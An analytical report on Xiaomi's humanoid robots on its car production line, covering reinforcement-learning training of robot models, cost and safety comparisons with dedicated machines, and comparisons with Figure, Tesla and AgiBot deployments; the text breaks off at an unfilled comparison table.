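A vision-language-action model is usually first trained to imitate people steering the robot through a job. It learns to reproduce their movements, including their hesitations. It also has few examples of how to recover from mistakes those people never made, so a small error can put the robot in an unfamiliar position, where the next error is likely to be larger.

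In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the job itself, and training makes the actions that worked more likely. Xiaomi hasn't published the method it uses at the nut station, but *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning method in detail. The paper comes from Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π0.5 model.

In their method, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every time step costs the robot one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many points the robot will still lose. The advantage of an action measures how much better or worse it turned out than the value function had predicted:

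$$A = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step, *V* is the predicted value of an observation *o*, and *N* is the number of steps the action takes.

Suppose a nut is resting crooked on its pin. The robot loses one point for each second and 100 points for a failure. From this position, it usually needs another 5 seconds and fails 15% of the time, so the position's value is −5 − 15 = −20.

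In one recorded attempt, the robot pushes down for 2 seconds and wedges the nut. It now needs another 4 seconds and has a 36% chance of failing, which gives a value of −40. The advantage of pushing is:

$$-2 + (-40) - (-20) = -22$$

In another attempt, the robot spends the 2 seconds lifting the nut and turning it. It again needs another 4 seconds, but the chance of failure is now only 2%, so the value is −6. The advantage is:

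$$-2 + (-6) - (-20) = +12$$

The robot's main network then trains on both recordings, with the push labeled with the text "Advantage: negative" and the lift with "Advantage: positive". It learns to produce either movement, depending on the label. When the robot goes back to work, the label is always positive, so the robot lifts and turns the nut more often. Its new attempts provide data for another round, although Amin and colleagues found that one round was often enough for a large improvement.

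This approach would suit Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which is trained with flow matching. Many standard reinforcement learning methods need the probability that the network would choose a particular action, and networks trained this way don't readily provide it. Labelling the actions avoids the need for that probability. Xiaomi could also automate the scoring, since it says the robots' combined sensing supplies the rewards.

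### Results on real robots

Amin and colleagues tested the method on a pair of robot arms with simple grippers. The jobs included folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a commercial machine. On the two hardest jobs, espresso and varied laundry, the method more than doubled successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. In longer demonstrations, the system made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours.

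The training data also included corrections by people who took over when the robot was going wrong. Amin and colleagues labelled all of these as positive, assuming that experts would make good corrections. But they warned that taking over disrupts the robot's work and that the quality of corrections varies.

That assumption is riskier for a humanoid. *ROVE* (2026), from the robotics arm of the Chinese carmaker XPENG, describes experiments on a humanoid with dexterous hands. To take over, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset had to match the robot's pose, then control its whole body and fingers with little sense of touch. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the hand back before making any progress. A policy trained only to copy the corrections did worse than the original policy on both test tasks and often hesitated too.

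The team separated the operator's awkward start from the useful recovery that followed, and put the failure penalty at the boundary between them. It also changed the value function to give more weight to the better outcomes from each position, so that clumsy attempts would not lower the estimate for a situation from which the robot could recover. Videos of people doing the tasks provided more examples of recovery, which were scarce in the robot data.

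After three rounds, success at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45.0% to 80.0%, and success at putting bread into a toaster rose from 56.7% to 86.7%. These percentages could have come from as few as 20 and 30 attempts, respectively, so the exact gains are uncertain. Adding demonstrations without reinforcement learning also helped, but robots trained only on demonstrations rarely recovered from their mistakes.

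| Test | Success before | Success after | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, loading nuts | 90.2% | 98% | 80% |
| *ROVE*, putting bread in a toaster | 56.7% | 86.7% | 69% |
| *ROVE*, erasing a whiteboard | 45.0% | 80.0% | 64% |
| Li and colleagues, grasping with touch | 71.0% | 84.3% | 46% |

Xiaomi's reduction in failures is the largest, even though its robots started from the highest success rate. A reduction that large is believable for a single job that uses the same kind of nut and the same pin every time, particularly if engineers could also adjust the equipment. But none of these experiments achieved as much by changing the robot's training or its use of touch, which is another reason to suspect several causes.

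### Was it Xiaomi-Robotics-1?

The new model that Xiaomi published two days after the July announcement could explain the increase only if it ran at the nut station. No source says that it did, and Guo and colleagues don't mention the station in their paper. Xiaomi could have used the model privately before publishing it, but the published training data has little to do with loading nuts.

The 100,000 hours of data came from people using handheld grippers, without a robot, while cameras recorded their movements in homes, shops, offices, industrial sites and outdoors. Press accounts have misdescribed this data. Maxam writes of "100,000 hours of real-world robot data". Christa calls it "operational data" and takes the model as evidence that Xiaomi feeds data from its own production back into its robots.

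This is much cheaper than steering a robot by remote control, and one person can record in many different places. Labelling the recordings by hand would have been slow, so Guo and colleagues cut them into short clips and had another AI model describe how the gripper and the objects moved in each. Labelling the whole collection took about two weeks.

The second stage of training, which used about 10,000 hours of data, was the first to include robots. More than 7,200 hours came from Xiaomi's own two-armed and wheeled robots in various household environments. The rest came from public robot datasets and more carefully labeled handheld recordings. This stage taught the model to control robots and follow ordinary instructions.

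Guo and colleagues then measured how much the handheld recordings helped. They used about 20,000 hours of them to limit the computing needed. They tested the robots on four household jobs, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa, in rooms new to the model. Without this first stage of movement training, the model succeeded 26% of the time. The rate was 53% with 2,500 hours of recordings and 75% with the full 20,000. For storing shoes alone, it rose from zero to 75%.

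A larger network also helped. With the same 20,000 hours, success rose from 61% at 2.6 billion parameters to 75% at 5.1 billion and 79% at 10.5 billion.

These experiments are good evidence that broad experience helps a robot cope with new places, but the gains shrank as the data grew. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours reduced the failure rate only from 31% to 25%. If every further doubling cut failures by the same proportion, reaching 98% success would take nearly 12 more doublings, or tens of millions of hours. This extrapolation is crude, but it suggests why a company would also want its robots to practice at the station itself.

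The paper's tests on new jobs are more relevant to the factory. Guo and colleagues gave the model an average of less than 10 hours of extra data per job for packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. It succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 40% for π0.5. Each job had only ten trials, so the model succeeded in 30 out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. It refilled the printer, which involves handling floppy sheets of paper, in 70% of trials, compared with 20% for the better of the two older models.

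A model like this could therefore give engineers a better starting point at a new station, but it would still need more training for the job. Even the November apartment trial, which used Xiaomi-Robotics-1, required hundreds of additional hours of data, according to 凤凰网科技. Adapting the model to the nut station could require more changes, because the published training used grippers and the factory humanoids have fingers.

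The model also set records on four simulated benchmarks. The table gives average success rates alongside the best earlier result in the paper's comparison.

| Benchmark | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (kitchen tasks) | 74.5% | 72.6% |
| RoboCasa365 (a larger set of kitchen tasks) | 57.4% | 46.6% |
| VLABench (tasks that test language and reasoning) | 59.1% | 53.2% |
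| RoboDojo (a broad test of robot skills) | 13.9% | 8.8% |

These rates can't be compared with the 98%, because the benchmarks vary the objects, scenes and instructions, while the nut station repeats one job. The model succeeded only 18.8% of the time on the RoboDojo tasks that require precision, the ability closest to placing a nut.

Xiaomi also released Xiaomi-Robotics-U0, a generative model with 38 billion parameters. Christa reports that it scored 73.64 on the WorldArena benchmark, the highest of 126 models, but doesn't connect the model with the nut station.

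### Why the last few points are the hardest

A more reliable robot produces fewer failures to learn from. If one cause accounted for half of the failures in March, it affected about 5% of cycles, and the robots would have produced 100 examples of it in five or six shifts. A fault that affects one cycle in 1,000 would account for a twentieth of the failures in July, and collecting 100 examples of it would take about 264 shifts.

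The remaining failures also tend to have different causes. If they all came from ordinary variation in the robot's aim, reducing its typical error by another 10% would be enough to go from 98% to 99%, based on the bell-curve example. But a damaged nut, a dirty pin or a misleading reflection can make even a robot with excellent aim fail. Each may need its own solution, and fixing one does little to prevent the others.

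Fixing one fault can also cause others. If new training removes a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cycles but causes two failures per 1,000 cycles where the robot used to succeed, the robot becomes less reliable. Engineers would need thousands of cycles to notice so small a change.

One way to speed up the work is to create failures on purpose. The XPENG team started some of its recordings partway through a task to give the robot more practice at the later stages. 凤凰网科技 reports that for the apartment trial, Xiaomi recorded operators taking over from the robot and people deliberately pushing it. At the nut station, a worker could set nuts crooked on the pin and collect 100 examples in an afternoon, but only of faults the engineers already know about.

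## Why use a humanoid instead of an ordinary industrial robot?

The main reason to use a humanoid is that it might move between jobs without new equipment. A simpler machine would probably be faster, cheaper and more reliable at any one of the three jobs in Xiaomi's trial. The choice therefore depends on how often the work changes and how much engineering each change takes.

### The case for a humanoid

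Lei Jun wrote on 5 November 2026 that a humanoid can suit more jobs and settings without hardware changes, according to 凤凰网科技. He was answering questions on the social media site Weibo.

A conventional robot cell consists of an arm, a gripper, fixtures, guards and a program, all designed around one job. When the job changes, engineers may have to rebuild much of the cell. If Lei is right, a humanoid would need only new training.

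Xiaomi also designed its robot to fit stations made for people. It is 1.7 metres tall, to match the workers on the line, and has 66 joints. According to RFID世界网's *小米21自由度仿生灵巧手* (2026), Xiang Diyun, the head of Xiaomi's robotics business, said the team based the joints on the movements in more than 2,000 factory jobs. Because the stations suit both people and robots, a worker can take over if the robot breaks down.

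Supporters also point out that Xiaomi owns the factory. Carmakers guard their production methods, so a robot company working in someone else's plant may be given a station to work at but little access to the plant's data. 凤凰网科技 contrasts Xiaomi with the American company Figure, which has tested its humanoids at BMW. Xiaomi can connect its robots to the factory's systems and use every failed grasp for training.

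But this is an argument for owning a factory, since an ordinary arm could collect data there too. The human shape matters more for data recorded from people. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of robot hands, explains that a hand with human-like joints and camera positions can copy recorded human movements with less error. In one experiment in the survey, a more human-like robot gained more from the same human data.

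Xiaomi's robots have produced little data so far. In July, the Chinese portal NetEase ran an interview with Xiaomi's You Yangwei under a headline estimating that robotics was ten million hours of data short of its "GPT-3.5 moment", a reference to the model behind the first ChatGPT. Two robots working two shifts a day, 250 days a year, would take 1,250 years to record that much. A thousand robots would take two and a half years, so the factory becomes a large source of data only if Xiaomi first deploys many robots.

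Lei expects that to happen. In an interview published on 18 November, he said such robots could become a bigger industry than cars. He also conceded that few uses of AI were ready for deployment and relatively few companies were making money from it, according to 凤凰网科技's *雷军：AI手机等领域想象空间大，未来三四年或迎颠覆性时刻* (2026).

### What a simpler machine could do

Loading the nuts looks like the easiest job to automate without a humanoid. A feeder already presents the nuts, the pin is always in the same place, and a machine does the tightening. A small fixed arm could carry each nut the short distance from the feeder to the pin. Engineers could add a gripper that holds the nut by its internal ridges, or a mechanism that turns each nut to the right angle before the arm picks it up. The same equipment might remain usable for as long as Xiaomi makes that casting.

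A dedicated machine would also suit box folding if the plant used only one or two types of box. If the boxes came in many sizes with many kinds of latches, the machine would need more adjustable parts, and a two-armed robot would become more attractive.

The panels are the best argument for an adaptable robot, because they bend and come in several versions. But the hardest part of reaching them is partly due to the humanoid's shape. It leans over the box and puts a hand on the edge to avoid falling. An arm mounted above the box could reach all three rows without leaning or risking a fall.

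A robot can also have two arms and good hands without legs. Automated carts already bring the boxes to the panel station, so the floor there must suit wheels. Legs would help a robot climb steps or get into a car body to fit a part, but none of the three jobs requires either.

Xiaomi itself uses wheels where they are convenient. The robot that picked up fallen panels in November had a wheeled base, and so did the one that tidied the staff apartment building. The parts maker Fulin, whose customers include Volkswagen and BYD, bought nearly 100 wheeled, two-armed robots from AgiBot in 2025, according to the Shanghai government.

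Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, predicted in his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that within 15 years the machines people call humanoids would mostly have wheels. He also doubted that robots could learn fine hand skills mainly from video, because video doesn't record touch.

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, concluded that "true multipurpose humanoids are far off yet" in a report quoted in humanoid.guide's *China’s humanoid robot hands race targets useful manipulation*. The federation represents makers of conventional robots, who would lose business if humanoids replaced their products. Even so, Xiaomi's results don't contradict this conclusion, since the company has reported on only three jobs.

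### Legs, falls and safety standards

A fixed arm draws power from the mains and can work all day. In the November trial, each humanoid had to leave for a charger after about three hours. Xiaomi hasn't published the battery's capacity, but if it held 2 kilowatt-hours, the robot's power use would average about 670 watts. At 0.8 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an eight-hour shift would cost around 4 yuan. That is cheap, but another robot has to cover the station while the first one charges.

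The arms and computers use some of that power, but a robot standing with bent knees has to keep its leg motors working even when it isn't moving. A wheeled robot can stand still using almost no power, and it could stay plugged in while it works at one station.

Falls are a bigger problem. If a 60-kilogram robot fell and its centre of mass dropped 0.8 metres, it would release about 470 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram part falling from nearly 5 metres. A falling robot 1.7 metres tall can also hit someone well beyond the reach of its arms. Brooks advised people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot, which would be difficult at neighbouring stations on a car line.

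Legs also complicate the emergency stop. On most industrial arms, the stop cuts the power and brakes lock the joints, so the arm stays where it is. A humanoid with locked joints might remain standing if both feet were flat on the floor, but it would topple if it was leaning or mid-step. To stop safely, it may have to keep its motors on for another second or two while it steps back or kneels, and that movement could be towards the person who pressed the button.

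Existing safety standards are mostly written for robots that are stable without power. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was written around arms fixed in place and was revised in 2025. The American R15.08 standard covers arms on mobile bases. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright, but it was still a draft in 2025.

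Without a finished standard, a factory has to assess the risks of each installation itself and may fence off the robot or keep staff nearby. Accounts of Xiaomi's 2026 trials don't name a standard that its robots meet.

### Three jobs in four months

Xiaomi's best evidence that its humanoids can do varied work is that they went from one reported job to three between March and July. The jobs are quite different, which shows that one development team can teach humanoids more than one kind of work.

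Xiaomi's use of humanoids for both nuts and panels is weaker evidence for Lei's claim that the hardware need not change. Xiaomi hasn't reported moving a single robot from the nuts to the panels and back, and it may have used different robots for the two jobs. If the robots held the panels with suction cups, as the November account suggests, and the nuts with fingers, the jobs used different hardware.

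The work also took longer than four months, since trials on the line began in 2025. The engineering effort behind each job is unknown, but if ten engineers spent two months on the panels, those 20 months of skilled labour could cost more than a conventional robot cell.

At two new jobs every four months, Xiaomi would need about 300 years to cover the 1,827 factory procedures it recorded for its new hand. The pace should increase if the robots can reuse skills, and many procedures probably resemble each other. Publishing the engineering hours for each new job would be a useful test of this. If the tenth job took a tenth of the work of the first, the case for humanoids would be much stronger.

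### A hand based on factory work

Xiaomi presented the new hand on 27 October 2026. The company wanted to know how many degrees of freedom a hand needs for factory work, because each independently moving joint adds weight, heat and another part that can fail.

To find out, the team used the 1,827 recorded work procedures, each a written set of steps for one task. The team had filmed the procedures from several angles and captured the workers' hand movements, according to Gasgoo's *Opting Out of the Degrees of Freedom Race* (2026). The October reports place the work at Xiaomi's manufacturing pilot centre, while the November account in 凤凰网科技 places it in the final assembly shop.

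Several reports mention coverage of 70.8%. This is the share of procedures that Xiaomi recorded, 1,827 of the 2,579 in the sections it studied. The company hasn't published the share that the hand can perform. IT之家's *小米官宣 21 自由度仿生灵巧手* (2026), which draws directly on the announcement from Xiaomi's technology account, describes grasping tests in simulation with digital models of real tools and parts, but doesn't report any procedures completed by the physical hand.

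The team first measured how much workers used each joint:

$$\text{utilisation} = \frac{\text{range of movement during the task}}{\text{average full range of the joint}}$$

A joint that can bend 100 degrees and moves through 60 during a task has a utilisation of 60%. Nearly every joint movement had a utilisation above 50%. These figures describe how people do the work, but they don't establish how far each joint has to move, since a person with a stiff finger might do the same job by moving the wrist more.

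Xiaomi then looked for joints that move together, and considered combining them when the correlation between their movements was above a threshold such as 0.8. The joint nearest the fingertip usually bends about a third as far as the middle joint of the same finger, so one motor can drive both.

Finally, the team simulated hands with different numbers of degrees of freedom repeatedly grasping objects. Hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved an average stable-grasp rate 15% to 38% higher than hands with 6 to 15, according to 凤凰网科技's *小米设计21自由度仿生手* (2026). The gains slowed markedly from 23 upwards, so Xiaomi chose 21.

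The published accounts don't give the underlying success rates. If the simpler hands succeeded 60% of the time, a relative gain of 15% to 38% would raise the rate to between 69% and 83%. If the gain is instead 15 to 38 percentage points, the rate would be between 75% and 98%. In most factory jobs, the robot also has to fit the object somewhere after getting a steady hold on it.

Pei calls the work a vendor study rather than a controlled academic experiment, but finds it consistent with results from other robotic hands. One with 17 degrees of freedom, for example, can make all 33 grasps in a standard list of human grasps. However, some much cheaper hands can do the same, so the test no longer distinguishes good hands from adequate ones.

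Most of the new hand's joints move by tendons, thin cords pulled by motors in the forearm. This keeps the palm down to 324 grams, so the arm can move it more easily. Tendons stretch over time, which makes the fingers harder to control, and Xiaomi added sensors to measure the tension in the tendons. Motors inside the hand drive another five degrees of freedom, in joints that carry less load.

There are 26 motors in total, and heat builds up where they are packed together. Software predicts the temperatures five to ten minutes ahead, with an error of less than 3°C. The hand has a covering that staff can replace, with 1,500 touch-sensing points spaced 1 millimetre apart on the fingers and 2 millimetres apart on the palm.

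For a single job, a much simpler hand may be enough. *Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method for designing a hand around recorded human movements. On three test tasks, hands with only three powered degrees of freedom reproduced the required motion. For inserting a key, mechanically linking some of the joints reduced the error from 2.93 to 1.10 millimetres. These tests were much narrower than factory work, but they suggest that the nut station doesn't need a hand with 21 degrees of freedom. Xiaomi's hand would be worth its extra cost if it did many different jobs.

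### What would an hour of work cost?

Xiaomi hasn't published a price for its robot, so any calculation needs assumptions. As a rough starting point, AgiBot sold nearly 100 robots to Fulin for "tens of millions of yuan", which suggests between 200,000 and 900,000 yuan each. Those robots had wheels, and the deal may have included software and support.

Suppose a humanoid costs 400,000 yuan and works two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year, for four years. Spread over those 16,000 hours, the purchase price comes to 25 yuan an hour. Maintenance at 10% of the price each year adds 10 yuan an hour, and electricity adds about 1 yuan. A technician who costs 80 yuan an hour and looks after ten robots adds 8 yuan.

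The hand's cost needs a separate estimate because it wears out sooner. Pei gives a 2026 price of about $6,500 (45,500 yuan at 7 yuan to the dollar) for a hand with 22 degrees of freedom. An earlier Xiaomi hand passed a test of 150,000 grips, according to gmt8press' *Lei Jun reveals new progress of Xiaomi's robot team* (2026). At one grip every 76 seconds, that is about 3,170 hours, or nine and a half months of two-shift work. If the hand lasted that long and only one of the robot's two hands did the gripping, it would cost about 14 yuan an hour. It might last longer, since passing the test only shows that a hand can survive at least 150,000 grips.

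The total is 58 yuan an hour. If a worker costs the factory 60 yuan an hour, including insurance and other benefits, the two are almost equal. This comparison assumes that one robot does the work of one person at the same speed, and it leaves out the cost of failures and of teaching the robot its job. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of the humanoid per hour |
|---|---|
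| Starting case | 58 yuan |
| Robot costs 200,000 yuan | 41 yuan |
| Robot costs 900,000 yuan | 102 yuan |
| Robot lasts two years | 83 yuan |
| Robot works one shift a day | 93 yuan |
| One technician for every two robots | 90 yuan |
| One technician for every robot | 130 yuan |
| Hand costs 120,000 yuan and lasts three months | 164 yuan |

How long the hand lasts makes the biggest difference. The last row is plausible, since the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in an August 2026 headline that hands costing well over 100,000 yuan last a few months at most. A lower robot price would not offset the cost of replacing hands that often.

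Supervision matters almost as much. In November, Xiaomi had safety staff standing by for two humanoids. Even one person supervising both would bring the cost to 90 yuan an hour, well above the worker's. The robots can save money only if one technician can look after many of them.

### Humanoid or dedicated machine?

Compared with a dedicated machine, the humanoid's advantage depends on how long the job lasts. Suppose a conventional cell costs *F* yuan to build for one job, and teaching the humanoid the same job costs *E* yuan. If the humanoid costs 58 yuan an hour to use and the cell costs 9 yuan an hour to run, their total costs are equal after this many hours:

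$$H = \frac{F - E}{58 - 9}$$

If the cell costs 300,000 yuan and teaching the humanoid is free, the humanoid is cheaper only for jobs shorter than about 6,100 hours, or 18 months of two-shift work. If teaching the humanoid costs 200,000 yuan, the break-even point falls to six months. If teaching it costs as much as building the cell, the humanoid is never cheaper.

Car models usually stay in production for years, so these numbers favour a dedicated machine for the nuts. A humanoid could be the cheaper choice for the soft panels. If a cell that could handle every version of them cost 1.5 million yuan, a humanoid that cost 200,000 yuan to teach would remain cheaper for more than six years.

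A wheeled robot with the same arms, hands and software would have the same advantage at the panel station. It would probably be cheaper to buy and easier to make safe, so legs would be worth their extra cost only at other stations that wheels can't reach.

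## How does Xiaomi's result compare with other humanoids in factories?

No other carmaker or robot company has published figures that allow a direct comparison with Xiaomi's 98%. Figure's robots at BMW have worked far longer, but Figure has published its target success rate, not the rate it achieved. AgiBot reports a rate of over 99.9%, but for a wheeled robot doing a different job. Tesla has said more about building its Optimus robots than about the work they do.

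### Figure 02: loading sheet metal at BMW

In January 2024, Figure signed a commercial agreement with BMW to use its humanoids at the carmaker's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina (Paul Tan's Automotive News, *BMW Plant Spartanburg to use Figure end-to-end AI robot*, 2024). A first trial later that year lasted several weeks, and BMW Group described it as a way to find out where humanoids might be useful. No robots stayed at the plant afterwards. In November 2024, a Figure video showed the company's second model, Figure 02, making up to 1,000 placements a day (BimmerLife, *Humanoid Robot Figure 02 Flexes Upgrades at BMW Plant Spartanburg*, 2024).

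The main deployment followed in 2025. The robot moved sheet-metal parts from racks or bins to a welding fixture, where conventional industrial robots welded them. The job resembles the one at Xiaomi's nut station, where the humanoid also only loads the parts and another machine fastens them.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports totals of more than 1,250 hours of running time, 90,000 parts and 30,000 cars, in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. BMW confirms the number of cars in a press release (Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*), but says the deployment lasted ten months, while Figure says eleven.

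These totals are consistent. Each cycle involved three parts, so 90,000 parts would be 30,000 cycles, or one per car. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks. That matches the six months of daily running Figure mentioned, so the rest of the period was probably testing and setup. The robots worked more than 400 times as long as Xiaomi's three-hour run at the nut station, and more than 150 times as long as its eight-hour panel shift.

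Figure set three targets for the job. The whole cycle had to take no more than 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading. The robot had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of the cycles in each shift. It also had to complete each shift with zero interventions, meaning that no one had to pause or reset it.

Figure hasn't published how often the robots met these targets. It does refer to interventions that it logged, so people evidently had to step in at least sometimes. The totals also give a rough average for the running time per cycle:

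$$\frac{1{,}250 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds}}{30{,}000 \text{ cycles}} = 150 \text{ seconds}$$

That is nearly twice the required 84 seconds, but it doesn't prove the robots were slow. They may have spent much of the time waiting for the fixture or a stopped line. Figure hasn't said how many robots it used, and if several ran at once, it may also have added their hours together.

At this average, a ten-hour shift has 240 cycles. Meeting the 99% target would mean no more than two failed cycles per shift, while a 98% success rate would mean about five.

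Figure reported that the forearm was its robot's most common point of hardware failure, because it packs three degrees of freedom, electronics and a lot of heat into a small space. For the next model, Figure removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist. Xiaomi has published nothing similar about breakdowns at its stations.

Figure estimates that its robots also walked at least 1.2 million steps during the BMW job, or about 40 per cycle. Xiaomi's robots stand in one place at the nut station, so the BMW job tested walking much more thoroughly.

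### Figure 03: sorting parts at BMW

On 30 June 2026, two weeks before Xiaomi's July update, Figure announced that its newer model, Figure 03, had arrived in one of Spartanburg's assembly and logistics halls. The date comes from 智东西's *Figure03机器人入驻宝马美国工厂，执行真实物流工作* (2026).

The new job was sequencing, the same kind of work as Xiaomi's panel station. According to Torka, the parts arrive unsorted in large containers. The robot picks them out, sorts them into a trolley and takes it to a collection point. An automated vehicle then carries the parts to the assembly workers.

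Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes the robot holding thin-walled parts with both hands while it steps and shifts its weight, then fitting each part into the correct slot. The robot also pulls a heavy metal cart along the line. One neural network, Helix 02, controls its hands, arms, torso and feet directly from camera images. By contrast, the system Xiaomi described in March has a separate controller for balance.

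Figure calls this a "first demonstration" and gives no success rate, cycle time, running time or count of interventions, so the announcement shows that the robot can do the job but not how reliably. BMW says in its release that Figure 03 "will now start" at Spartanburg and that development is continuing both at the plant and at Figure, which also suggests an early stage.

### Did Xiaomi match or surpass Figure 03?

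In a 14 July IT168 article, 辛 describes Xiaomi's robot as level with Figure 03 and ahead of it in several respects. 辛 also calls Xiaomi the only manufacturer to have completed a job of the same difficulty in a real factory.

The first part of the claim is reasonable if it refers to the type of work. Both robots take car parts from a container and put them into the right slots, and both have to correct for parts that are slightly out of place. But each job may have a difficulty that the other lacks. Xiaomi's panels are long and soft, so they bend and catch on the rack. Figure's robot has to walk while handling parts and then move the cart itself, whereas automated carts did the transport at Xiaomi's station in November.

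The evidence that Xiaomi is ahead is much weaker. 辛 says that Xiaomi's robot showed more lasting stability, citing the uncut 15-minute video, but companies choose how much video to release. Figure 02 had worked ten-hour shifts at BMW the year before, although with metal parts. In May 2026, Figure also broadcast an unedited eight-hour run of humanoids sorting packages, according to *Figure AI live-streams an 8-hour unbroken Helix-02 shift* (2026), an article on an unsigned website. That run wasn't in a car factory, so it doesn't contradict Xiaomi's narrower claim about flexible car parts, but it makes a 15-minute video a poor basis for calling Xiaomi's robots more durable.

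辛 also praises the robot's humanlike movements, such as leaning on the edge of the box. These help it reach the panels, but they don't prove that it makes fewer mistakes than Figure 03. Xiaomi published a 90% success rate for its panel job and Figure published none for its own, so Figure 03 could have done better or worse.

The word "only" has little support either, because the article names no competitor's sequencing work except Figure's.

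In November, Xiaomi's robots sorted panels for a full shift, which is better evidence of endurance at this job than anything in Figure's June announcement. It doesn't show which company's robot sorts parts better, because there is no panel count or error rate for either one.

### Tesla's Optimus: from promises to production

In January 2025, Elon Musk said Tesla's internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year. He was confident that several thousand of them would be "doing useful things" by the end of the year (quoted in Electrek, 2026).

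A year later, on Tesla's January 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked how many robots were doing production work in the company's factories and how they had affected output. Musk gave no number. He said Optimus was still in research and development and was "not in usage in our factories in a material way", according to a transcript. The robots had done some basic tasks, but Tesla retired old versions as it developed new ones, and they were in the factory mainly to learn.

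Electrek summarised Musk's remarks as an admission that no Optimus was doing useful work, and 辛 used a similar version to make Xiaomi's progress look more impressive. Musk's own words were a little softer, and they are consistent with TechRepublic's March report that the robots were already doing basic factory tasks. Both descriptions fit a robot that Tesla was trying out in its plants but didn't depend on for production.

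Since then, Tesla has made much more progress in building the robots than in putting them to work. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites the technology news site The Information as reporting that output rose from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August. Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. It keeps those in its factories in supervised areas and programs them for specific tasks. The version it was building in September was not the one it plans to sell.

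In October, Tesla announced that the first Optimus robots to meet its mass-production standard had come off the line in Fremont, California. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) points out that Tesla's quarterly report gave no output, order or revenue figures for them. Musk expected deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, the robot's hands, durability and AI all needed more work first, and Musk wanted to be sure that a robot wouldn't wear out after a month.

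The hand and forearm are therefore a weak point for both American companies. Xiaomi has at least published an endurance test for an earlier hand, but the test was done in a laboratory and did not record failures on the production line.

Tesla also lacks data. It plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. They would generate far more data than the two robots Xiaomi reported at its nut station, although much of it might have little to do with any one factory job.

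At Tesla's shareholder meeting in early December, Musk set a target of large-scale production in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to 财联社's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). In January he had expected significant volumes around the end of 2026. These dates don't show how well the robots work, and Tesla's earlier forecasts are a reason to treat such schedules with caution.

### AgiBot's wheeled robots

AgiBot has clearer evidence of commercial demand. Fulin, a Chinese parts maker, tried out AgiBot's A2-W robots before buying nearly 100 of them in 2025. The robots had been at the plant for about a month when AgiBot broadcast them moving boxes between assembly stations, and Fulin agreed to the purchase soon afterwards.

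The Shanghai government's article describes the robots as working with "almost zero errors", but gives no error count. Fulin's engineering director, Deng Yang, said they were better than traditional automation at avoiding obstacles and correcting errors. Deng could see the robots' everyday performance, so the purchase is useful evidence. But a company that has just announced a large order has little reason to criticise what it bought.

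AgiBot has also put its G2 robots to work at Longcheer's tablet factory in Nanchang. The robots collect tablets, place them in inspection equipment and return them afterwards. In a press release, AgiBot (2026) reported an output of about 3,000 units per shift over more than 64 hours of cumulative continuous operation, with downtime below 4%.

AgiBot separately reported a time of 19 to 20 seconds per operation. If each tablet needed one operation, 3,000 tablets would take one robot about 16 hours, or two robots roughly one eight-hour shift. AgiBot reported that cycle time and its 99.9% success rate alongside more than 140 hours of operation, so those figures may cover a different period or site from the 3,000 tablets.

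The release also says that AgiBot connected the robots to the production line within 36 hours. Xiaomi hasn't published a setup time for any of its stations. A short setup, if typical, would support the argument that general-purpose robots can move between jobs cheaply, but AgiBot doesn't say whether the 36 hours included training the robots for the task.

These robots have two arms but move on wheels, so they don't have to balance on legs. Their results are therefore more relevant to whether a factory needs a versatile robot than to whether it needs one that walks.

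### Other companies

Several other manufacturers have announced plans or orders, which are harder to compare with a success rate. Hyundai, which owns the American robot maker Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that the Atlas humanoid would begin sequencing parts at its car plant in Georgia in 2028. In 2025, UBTech, a robot maker in Shenzhen, announced orders worth more than a billion yuan for its Walker humanoids. Some of the orders came from centres that collect training data, so the total doesn't measure how much factory work the robots do.

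The American company Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its Digit humanoids had moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes, though in a warehouse rather than a factory. The logistics company GXO runs the warehouse, which is in Georgia, and pays for the robots as a service. The total shows sustained use, but a success rate can't be calculated from it without the number of failed attempts.

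In October, Lambert judged XPeng and Boston Dynamics to be at least as far along as Tesla, despite Musk's claim that no competitor was close. IT之家 reported in November that XPeng, SAIC, Chery, NIO and Changan were all working to bring humanoids into their car factories. It said that installing wiring harnesses and assembling the car's interior would remain difficult for some time. TechRepublic reported that BMW also planned to pilot humanoids at its plant in Leipzig, Germany, in the summer of 2026.

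### The deployments side by side

The table covers the deployments with the most detailed public accounts. A dash means that the accounts discussed here give no figure.

| Robot and job | Robots | Running time | Cycle time | Success rate | Interventions | Reported by | Paying customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
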